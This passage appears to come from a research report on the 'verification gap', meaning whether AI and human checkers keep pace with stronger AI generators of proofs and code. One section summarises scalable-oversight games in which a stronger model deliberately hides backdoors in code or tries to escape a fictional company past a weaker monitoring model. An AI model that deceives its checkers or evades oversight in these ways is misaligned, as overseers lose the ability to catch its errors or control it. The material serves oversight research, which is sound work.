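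Independent checking has been patchy. Somebody outside OpenAI repeated the Lean check of the best-known result, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Other papers were hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

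At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that 42% of the results were formalised. It quoted Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the majority that had no Lean proof.

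### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement is the intended one. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formalised results matched their intended statements. They were not very worried about the zeta result, because its statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library. A statement built on hundreds of lines of new definitions would be much harder to judge.

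A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof in the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, with a faulty proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the model to write that argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which Lean accepted even though the written proof was still wrong.

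Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the mismatch matters little to someone who only needs the main theorem, but a mathematician who uses the lemma would be relying on a bound that Lean never checked.

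In software, formal proof can greatly reduce what people have to read. In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) proposes that engineers review perhaps 25 lines of formal specification instead of 5,000 lines of code. He estimates that this would cut human review by more than 90%, though he has not yet measured it. In his tests on five software components, having an agent specify and verify its own code cost up to 2.9 times as much as skipping those steps, and less than 1.4 times as much for three of the components. He used only one model and ran each condition three times, and the relative cost may be higher for larger programs.

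A short specification can still be useless. Suppose an agent proves that the fee is correct on every invoice that has a positive total and no items. No such invoice exists, so the theorem is true whatever the code does. Hickey's proposed system would catch this by requiring an example that meets the conditions. It would also plant bugs in the code and confirm that the proof then fails. These checks can expose an empty or weak specification, but they cannot supply a requirement that nobody thought of. If the specification required dropping duplicate refund requests, a correct proof would only confirm that the code drops them.

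## Whether automated checkers keep pace with stronger generators

A proof checker works only on claims written in formal logic. For most other work, the cheapest checker is another AI model that reads the output and accepts or rejects it. Developers use such models to filter answers, grade training data and review code. The advances that improve generators also improve these checkers, so the verification gap depends partly on which of the two improves faster.

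### How detection falls as generators improve

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, using each as both generator and checker. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). Every generator attempted each problem 64 times. The checkers then read a sample of the solutions without seeing the right answer, wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict.

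Most checkers accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and the share approached 100% when the generator was strong. The checkers were much less reliable at rejecting wrong solutions. In all three subjects, nearly every checker rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one.

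Zhou and colleagues propose that wrong solutions from weak generators are easier to detect because they contradict themselves, get simple arithmetic wrong or stop before reaching an answer. A strong generator is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the later steps look fine. When the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for surface errors in the wrong solutions, it found fewer in those from stronger generators. This fits the explanation but doesn't show how much of the drop in detection is due to there being fewer surface errors.

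Strong generators also tend to make their errors on harder problems, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore computed detection rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in its 64 attempts. This makes the comparison fair, but 68% and 17% are not the rates a user would see, because the weak generator's mistakes on easy problems are excluded. The exclusion may matter little for most of the checkers, whose detection rates did not depend consistently on difficulty. However, two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, detected errors better on easy problems. For such a checker, a strong generator's remaining errors would be hard to detect partly because they occur on hard problems.

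The 17% figure may not apply to current systems, for two reasons. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family, so they may have the same blind spots. The models are also old. The newest came out in April 2025, and current models solve far harder problems. Detection also fell when the two reasoning models did the checking, but by less, so newer checkers may reduce the problem without removing it.

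### What the drop does to escaped errors

A lower detection rate does not by itself mean that more errors go undetected, because the stronger generator also makes fewer of them. Zhou and colleagues measured detection rates of 68% for the weak generator and 17% for the strong one. Suppose the weak generator is wrong 40% of the time and the strong one 10%, and the checker accepts 95% of correct outputs from either.

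| Per 1,000 outputs | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong and rejected | 272 | 17 |
| Wrong and accepted | 128 | 83 |
| Correct but rejected | 30 | 45 |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 10% | 73% |

Under the harm identity, the checker misses 83% of the strong generator's errors, up from 32%, but escaped errors fall from 12.8% of outputs to 8.3%. The total number of escaped errors rises only if the number of outputs grows more than about 1.54 times (12.8 divided by 8.3). The lower escape rate also depends on the assumed error rates. If the strong generator were wrong more than about 15.4% of the time, more errors would escape per output than before. Knowing that errors are harder to detect is therefore not enough to tell whether the verification gap does more harm.

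Stronger generators make the checker less useful. It stops 272 errors and rejects 30 good outputs from the weak generator, but stops only 17 errors and rejects 45 good outputs from the strong one. A team that investigated every rejection of the strong generator's work would find that about three in four were false alarms. The team might reasonably switch the checker off, but escaped errors would then rise from 83 to 100.

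### When the checker improves too

A company that buys a better generator can also buy a better checker. Among the 15 models, those that solved more problems were generally also better at checking. This relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty but flattened out on hard ones. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both scored about 70% as checkers. The checking score is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions caught, so guessing would score 50%.

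One reason is that the checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own working in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than factoring 8,051. A checker that solves the problem again loses this advantage, so it has to be about as good as the generator, at least on that problem.

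Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters that keep only the solutions they accept. When the generator was strong and its errors were hardest to find, neither filter raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o's advantage shrank. Filtering did more for weaker generators. On one set of 181 problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without a checker and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both.

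### When the generator tries to get past the checker

Honest mistakes are one thing, but a generator might also try to deceive its checker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this as a game between a Guard, which does the checking, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get past it. They rated both with Elo, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

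1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard 400 points behind has about a 9% chance.

Each model also has a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The researchers assumed that skill in a particular role depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum ability, a model plays badly and small improvements don't help. Above it, skill rises in a straight line, and it stops rising once the model plays as well as the game allows. The slope of the line shows how many points of skill each point of general ability buys. Suppose the Guard always stays the same distance behind the Houdini in general ability, and both are on the rising part of their lines. Then

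G − H = constant + (Guard's slope − Houdini's slope) × Houdini's general rating

If the Guard's slope is steeper, the Guard gains ground as both improve, and if the Houdini's is steeper, the Guard loses ground.

The researchers ran four games. In Debate, the Guard judges between two Houdinis. In Mafia, a group of Guards tries to identify a hidden opponent through discussion. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a flaw that the Houdini may have hidden in a program. In Wargames, a role-play, the Guard tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company, and another model decides what happens. The Guard's slope was steeper in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, which is encouraging for checkers that keep pace with generators in general ability.

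Backdoor Code reports the opposite result. Stronger models were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models, which differs from what Zhou and colleagues found with honest errors.

The results are less encouraging when the checker is much weaker than the system it checks. Engels and colleagues estimated the following chances of successful oversight for a Houdini 400 general points above the starting Guard.

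| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is barely above the 50% expected from a coin flip. In the other games, a random player would almost never win. The chances generally fall further as the difference in ability grows.

These estimates are for a chain of checks rather than a single match: a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time. The researchers calculated the chances from their fitted lines, using the best number of checks for each game, without running any such chains. In the actual Backdoor Code matches, even the strongest Houdinis did not do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards, so the 10% figure depends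 heavily on extending the lines.

The games also leave out much of what matters in practice. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. The hidden flaws were simple and the programs short, while a real flaw can depend on several files. The calculation treats the links in a chain as independent, but a mistake at one link could make the next more likely to fail. A payments company's everyday bugs come from generators that are not trying to deceive anyone, so the success rates don't estimate how many of those bugs a reviewer would catch.

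### The generation-verification gap at larger scale

The machine-learning measure of the generation-verification gap, in which a wider gap means that checking helps more, gives a more favourable picture of checking at scale. Song and colleagues measured it in 2024 for models that judged their own answers to school and competition mathematics, sampling 128 answers to each problem. Very small models gained nothing from checking themselves. Among larger models, when the model reasoned about an answer before scoring it, the relative gap (the gain divided by the room left for improvement) rose steadily with the computing power used in training. Larger models had fewer errors to remove, and the absolute gap showed no similar trend.

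The drop from 68% to 17% came from holding the checker fixed while the generator improved. In the self-checking experiment, both improved together because they were the same model, so the two results need not conflict. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap widened with a better checker and narrowed with a better generator, which agrees with the later results.

Training can also close the gap. When a model repeatedly trained on the answers it had judged best, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's size. By then, the model had learned most of what it could from checking its own answers. A company that uses such a model may therefore gain little by asking it to check its work again.

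Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models plain, invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. With more training, most closed this gap, although one small model never fully caught up. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old facts collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

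Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts. The models could often neither recall nor verify old lottery numbers, about which little has been written, but did both well for recent share prices. Basketball scores from around 2013 fell in between. GPT 5.4 gave the right score about 50% of the time, but accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning effort did not close the gap, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, widened it. Self-checking is therefore most useful for facts that a model can recall only some of the time. As models learn more, these facts will probably become more obscure.

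The same study found that training a model on a changed fact can leave it worse at checking answers than at generating them. The models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Suppose the payments company raises its fee from 2% to 2.5%. A model trained on both versions of its rules could write the new fee into every invoice and still approve an invoice that charges the old one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject the song that had held a position the week before than a random song from the top ten.

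### Shared blind spots

A checker adds most when it catches the errors that its generator tends to make. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a formula from older work on software reliability to express this. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a mistake on a particular task, and t the chance that the tester would miss it. Averaged over all tasks, the share of outputs with an escaped error is

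average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the builder errs more often on tasks where the tester misses more errors. Suppose half the company's tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder errs on 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, and the tester misses 10% of errors on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. Multiplying the average error rate (10%) by the average miss rate (30%) gives an estimate that 3% of outputs will contain an escaped error, but the true figure is 4.6%. A company that measured the tester on bugs spread evenly over both kinds of task would therefore underestimate its escaped errors by about a third.

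Ghanem argues that models with similar training data will miss more of the same flaws, since a flaw that looks normal to the builder may also look normal to the tester. He offers this as a hypothesis for systems in which one family of models writes, defends and attacks software. Nobody has yet measured the effect across all three roles, though there is more evidence for pairs of models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually do so on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer. Among 130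 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though each was compared only with models from other developers.

The researchers also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The study measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and it shows a correlation rather than a cause.

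Tests on newer models have mostly given similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges had to pick the better of two answers. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one (a model anyone can download). Choosing a second judge from another company therefore helped less than choosing a different class of model.

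The size of this effect is easier to see in an example. If two judges err with probabilities p and q and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is

p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose two frontier judges are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of cases, but with a correlation of 0.42 the figure is 4.8%. If an open-weight judge that is wrong 20% of the time replaces one of them, and its errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the remaining judge's, both are wrong on 2.8% of cases. The less accurate judge is therefore the better second opinion, at least if somebody resolves the additional disagreements.

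More similar errors do not always mean more joint errors, because gains in accuracy can outweigh the loss of independence, as with detection rates. By the same formula, two older judges that were each wrong 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, would both be wrong on about 11% of cases.

The average correlation between pairs of checkers can understate the risk that they all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a frontier pool were wrong on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those questions. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer shared failures, and the excess remained when the pool contained only one model per provider.

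Some evidence of shared errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But the human range comes from earlier research, and the models are not recent. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster also errs in the same direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different and cheaper kind of automated judge. Its data could not separate several possible causes, including similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels.

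However, strong models can fail in different places. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most of the models deviated in closely matching patterns across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, the pair that performed best, had a correlation of only 0.12. This is one pair on a small set of tasks.

### Comparing independent programs

Engineers without a reliable checker have long had several teams write the same program and compared the results. If one version disagrees with the others, it is probably wrong. The method works best when the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programmers, whose programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Ghanem reports that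 its 48 programs also shared many failures, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Still, a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) ran a larger test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covering 224 problems, twelve models and five programming languages. Programs from different models were more diverse than those from a single model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem notes that voting among five versions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently. Even that improvement is worthwhile if the extra versions cost little to generate.

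Conventional tools are more independent. A fuzzer feeds a program random inputs and watches for crashes, so its result doesn't depend on whether the code looks plausible. A static analyser uses fixed rules to look for known kinds of fault. Both tools have limited coverage. A fuzzer might catch an invoice that crashes the payments service, but it would miss one that charges a cent too much, because that error doesn't cause a crash.

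### When the checker is wrong

Strong generators can expose faulty checkers. Suppose a coding benchmark has 100 problems, and the tests for five of them reject correct solutions. A model that can solve half the problems will fail about 52 or 53, but only two or three of those because of the faulty tests. A model that can solve 99 will fail about six, about five of them because of the faulty tests. Researchers who look through the stronger model's failures will therefore find the faulty tests much sooner. Until they do, the benchmark will make the model look weaker than it is and hide further progress.

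Even answers to mathematics problems can be hard to grade automatically, because a model may write a correct answer in an unexpected form. Zhou and colleagues therefore used other programs and two language models to recheck answers that their main grading program had marked wrong. Without that step, they would have counted some correct answers as errors and underrated any checker that accepted them.

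A faulty benchmark can also make a checker look better than it is. Ghanem describes an audit in which a model for finding security flaws in code had an F1 score of 68% on a widely used benchmark, and about 3% after researchers removed duplicate and mislabelled examples. F1 combines the share of flaws the model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Anyone relying on the original figure would have thought the verification gap was much narrower than it was.

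If 15 models are all marked wrong on a question, it can be difficult to tell whether they share a blind spot or the answer key is wrong. Agreement among strong models is a good reason to recheck the key, but not enough to change it, because their errors are correlated. A person has to look at the question, which is practical for 16 questions but much less so for thousands of daily code changes.

### Automated reviewers in use

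The best evidence that automated checkers can find serious errors comes from a competition run by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the 2025 final, systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and nobody had known about.

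The 86% figure may not carry over to code that AI writes. If a checker has the same blind spots as the generator, it will catch a larger share of the flaws that people plant than of the generator's own. The competition figures also do not show how many false alarms a maintainer would have to investigate in ordinary use. Older models could also be erratic. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, renaming parts of the code changed GPT-4's verdict about a security flaw in roughly one case in six.

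Companies are already using automated review while these questions remain open. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites figures from GitHub, the largest code-sharing platform, that put the number of reviews by its Copilot tool at more than 60 million, up tenfold in less than a year. More than one in five reviews on the platform now involve an agent. Osmani also has agents sort proposed changes to his own open-source projects, and says this has changed how he spends his time. These figures show that automated review has become cheap and popular enough to cover far more code, but they don't measure how many errors the reviews caught.

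Counts of problems are also hard to interpret. CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed changes in December 2025 and reported about 1.7 times as many issues in those written with AI as in those written by people alone. The company sells automated review, so it has a commercial interest in the result, as Osmani points out. Even if the count is right, it doesn't include the issues that the review missed.

An automated reviewer with a modest detection rate can help a great deal alongside human reviewers. Suppose the payments company's human reviewers miss 20% of errors, and it adds an AI reviewer that catches half of all errors and whose misses are independent of theirs. The share of errors that both miss is then 10%. If the human reviewers come to rely on the AI and start missing 40%, that share goes back up to 20%.

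## Whether human reviewers keep pace

AI can review as much code as a company will pay for, but human reviewers have limited hours, and training more of them takes years. Because of this difference, Catalini, Hui and Wu expect in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the work agents can do will outgrow the work people can check. This would widen the verification gap even if agents made fewer mistakes.

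### The measurability gap

Their model gives every task two costs. The first is the cost of having an agent do it:

cost to automate = D / (C × K)

D is the difficulty of the task, C is computing power, and K is the knowledge that agents can draw on, both public and private. The second is the cost of having a person check the result:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the *feedback delay* (the time it takes to learn whether the result was right), and S is the expert's accumulated experience. The delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee how a result will turn out. But experienced people also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their experience, checking becomes more expensive.

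A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person, and can afford to check the result when checking costs less than a given budget. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably.

Suppose the payments company has ten equally common tasks. Automating the easiest costs $20, the next $40, and so on up to $200, while a person would charge $100 for any of them. Checking the results costs $25, $50, and so on up to $250, and the company will spend at most $110 to check each one.

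| Situation | Tasks agents can do affordably | Tasks people can check affordably | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 points |
| Computing power doubles | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 50 points |
| Computing power doubles, experience falls by a fifth | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60 points |
| Computing power doubles, tools halve the feedback delay | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 points |

A gap of zero can be misleading. If the four tasks agents can do at the start are different from the four people can check, the company automates work it cannot afford to check. The model therefore also tracks the share of tasks in this dangerous group, which agents can do but the company cannot afford to check.

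The gap widens in the model because more computing power lets agents do more tasks affordably but doesn't increase the share that people can afford to check. As computing power grows without limit, agents can eventually do every task affordably, and the gap approaches the share of tasks that people can't afford to check. This result follows from the model's assumptions. Catalini, Hui and Wu don't estimate the cost of doing or checking tasks from data, and they treat the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given.

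### Whether checking stays tied to human time

AI can also make checking faster. Lean can check a formal proof within minutes, while a referee might take months to check a proof by hand, and better tests and logs can expose a faulty payment sooner. In the last row of the table, halving the delay closes most of the gap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends investing in such tools, so the disagreement is about whether they will improve as quickly as computing power makes automation cheaper.

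The formula may also overstate the cost of checking some kinds of work. It multiplies the wage by the whole delay, on the grounds that whoever approves a result remains responsible until the outcome is known. This makes sense for an investment. But a security flaw in code might take two years to surface, while the company pays the reviewer for only an hour of reading, which may be enough to find the flaw.

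A firm can also replace the expert with an AI checker. In the model, this costs very little, so the measured gap narrows, but the assumed penalty for shared blind spots multiplies the drift from human intent. If AI checking cuts the gap from 50 points to 10 but carries a tenfold penalty, agents drift twice as fast as they would without it.

Frontier judges do make correlated errors, so some penalty is reasonable. But adding a checker that can only reject outputs can't by itself let more errors through, however similar its mistakes are to the generator's. It makes things worse only if people respond by checking less themselves or handing over riskier work. Such false confidence is plausible, but people's response is an assumption in the model.

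### How junior work trains future reviewers

The model's third premise concerns where experts come from. People learn to judge work by doing it, and agents are taking over the routine jobs on which beginners used to learn. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the *missing junior loop*. In the simpler version of their model,

yearly change in S = practice on real work + simulated practice − d × S

where d is the share of experience that disappears each year. Suppose d is 10% and real work adds 0.5 units of experience a year. Experience then settles at 5 units. If agents take over half of that work, experience falls by about a fifth in five years, as in the third row of the table, and eventually by half. The company might notice little at first, because the experts it trained earlier would still be there.

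*Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites evidence that demand for entry-level workers is falling in occupations exposed to AI. This evidence supports the claim that fewer beginners will get practice, but it does not measure whether the next generation of reviewers will miss more errors. Finding that out could take a decade.

Simulated practice could make up for the loss. The company could ask junior engineers to find known faults in old versions of its code. In the example, this practice would have to add 0.25 units a year to keep experience at 5. If an hour of simulation teaches half as much as an hour of real work, replacing the lost work would take twice as many paid hours.

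The equation also leaves out what people learn from reviewing. A junior engineer who has to explain why an agent's refund code is wrong may learn as much as one who writes the code. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" will not learn much.

Experts also face what the paper calls the *codifier's curse*. When they correct an agent's work, they create data that developers can use to automate more of the experts' job. No single expert can prevent this by refusing, because a competitor can supply similar corrections. However, developers can also use the data to train better checkers, so the corrections could widen or narrow the gap.

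### What happened when companies adopted coding agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, studies what happens to human review. It uses records from Jellyfish, which software companies use to track their engineers' work. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes the November 2026 version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* report on an earlier version, with data to March 2026.

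Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare how a firm changed after adoption with how other firms changed over the same period. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes trends that affect the whole industry. It would give misleading results if firms tended to adopt agents just when their output was about to rise anyway.

| Change after adopting agents | Earlier version | November version |
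|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests (proposed sets of changes) | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% to merging | +56.1% to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In the earlier version, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. TechRadar's opening summary wrongly reports this 49% increase as a rise in comments. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, completed tasks had not become larger or more complex, so bigger tasks don't explain why the extra code produced so little finished software.

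Reviewers seem to have kept reading carefully. The November version estimates that firms put 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review. If both figures are firm-wide totals, review labour per line of code hardly changed, since the number of lines rose by 44%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly either. Woodruff had argued that most teams approved large amounts of AI code without much thought, but withdrew that claim after reading the study. He still notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

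AI took on little of this reviewing. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used some form of AI review, but Infobae reports that agents wrote only 23% of review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests. Hiring more people may not help quickly, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code, and a new engineer needs time to learn it. If agents write more of the code, people will also have fewer chances to learn it by writing it.

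By contrast, one company's chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but that figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The paper's preferred estimate, which removes changes that affected all developers in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase from using AI.

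The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because volume also grew, the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests with such comments still rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. At this company, careful reading depended on human hours, as the model assumes, and automation covered most of the remaining review.

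The two studies' results may differ because the target rewarded merged pull requests and not careful review. The company also sent some changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the period. Chen and Stratton's averages could include companies like this one alongside others that expanded human review.

A third study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), looked at how much extra code reaches users. It combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and compared similar developers before and after adoption. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. The average release therefore contained about 2.2 times as many commits as before.

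The researchers attribute this to a *weak link*, a slow human step that holds back the whole process. If a feature takes four days to write and four days to review and release, agents that write ten times as fast cut the total from 8 days to 4.4, and even instant coding would only cut it to 4. However, review is only one of the human steps, and some of the extra commits may have been for experiments that developers never meant to release.

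### What a flat revert rate shows

The extra code does not seem to have caused an obvious collapse in quality. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. That share should have risen if agents had routinely broken the company's software in ways that people noticed quickly. The share of submitted pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%. The researchers describe this as roughly flat, though the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

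But a revert only happens if somebody notices an error and decides to undo the change:

revert rate = share of changes with an escaped error × share of those errors noticed in time × share of those that people fix by reverting

Suppose 4% of changes contain an escaped error, people notice half of those errors, and they revert half of the changes where they notice one. The revert rate is then 1%. If the share with an escaped error doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the errors, and still revert half of those changes, the revert rate is still 1%. This could happen if people at a company read less of the code.

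Rapid growth also lowers the revert rate, because people usually revert a change some time after merging it. Suppose a company eventually reverts 2% of its changes, three months after merging them. If it merged 100 changes three months ago and merges 200 this month, it makes two reverts this month and its revert rate looks like 1%. The rate also doesn't measure total harm, which depends on volume too. At the company in the study, reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8.

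Bug fixes are harder to interpret. Developers there opened 2.6 times as many pull requests that fixed bugs. The extra fixes could have repaired old faults or new ones, and the researchers had no records to show which. They found that in the two weeks after merging AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. That is mildly reassuring about faults that appear quickly, but a security flaw can stay hidden for much longer.

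Averages can also hide differences between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that the odds of a revert ranged from 0.50 to 1.31 times the same baseline. If the baseline revert rate were 2%, the agents' rates would range from about 1% to 2.6%. The agents may have worked on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that one writes better code than another, but a company that uses the agent with the highest odds of a revert could learn little from an overall average.

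### Adoption is not capability

These studies measure what happens when people start using agents or use them more, not what would happen if a company switched to a better model while keeping the same amount of AI-written code. In the harm identity, adoption mainly raises V, the number of outputs, while a better model should also lower e, the share of outputs that are wrong.

He and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking for jumps in output after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each release coincided with a steep rise in AI use at the company, and the records did not show which model a developer was using. As a check, the researchers added a fake release in August 2025, a month with no new model. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the estimates are not reliable evidence about the effect of capability.

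*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* comes closer, because it compares three generations of tools. The cumulative effect on commits rose from 40% with autocomplete to 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But the later tools also do more of the work without user input, so the comparison can't separate the effects of capability and delegation.

Optimists predict that better code will need less review. Chen and Stratton say this could shrink much of the bottleneck, and Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer and his co-workers also expect better AI to ease the human constraints. Chen and Stratton's earlier data did not yet show this, as the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled after firms adopted agents.

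Completed tasks showed no significant change in the earlier version and a borderline significant 13.7% increase in the later one. This difference could be a first sign of improvement, or it could come from changes in the sample or the analysis. It is weak evidence about review, which still took more than 50% longer.

Evidence is mixed on whether each AI-written change takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size, they found no difference in the number of rounds, but the AI-written changes still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

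### Why people may miss rare errors more often

Even if better generators reduce the workload, they could make reviewers less alert. In experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. One explanation is that they learn not to expect a target and demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

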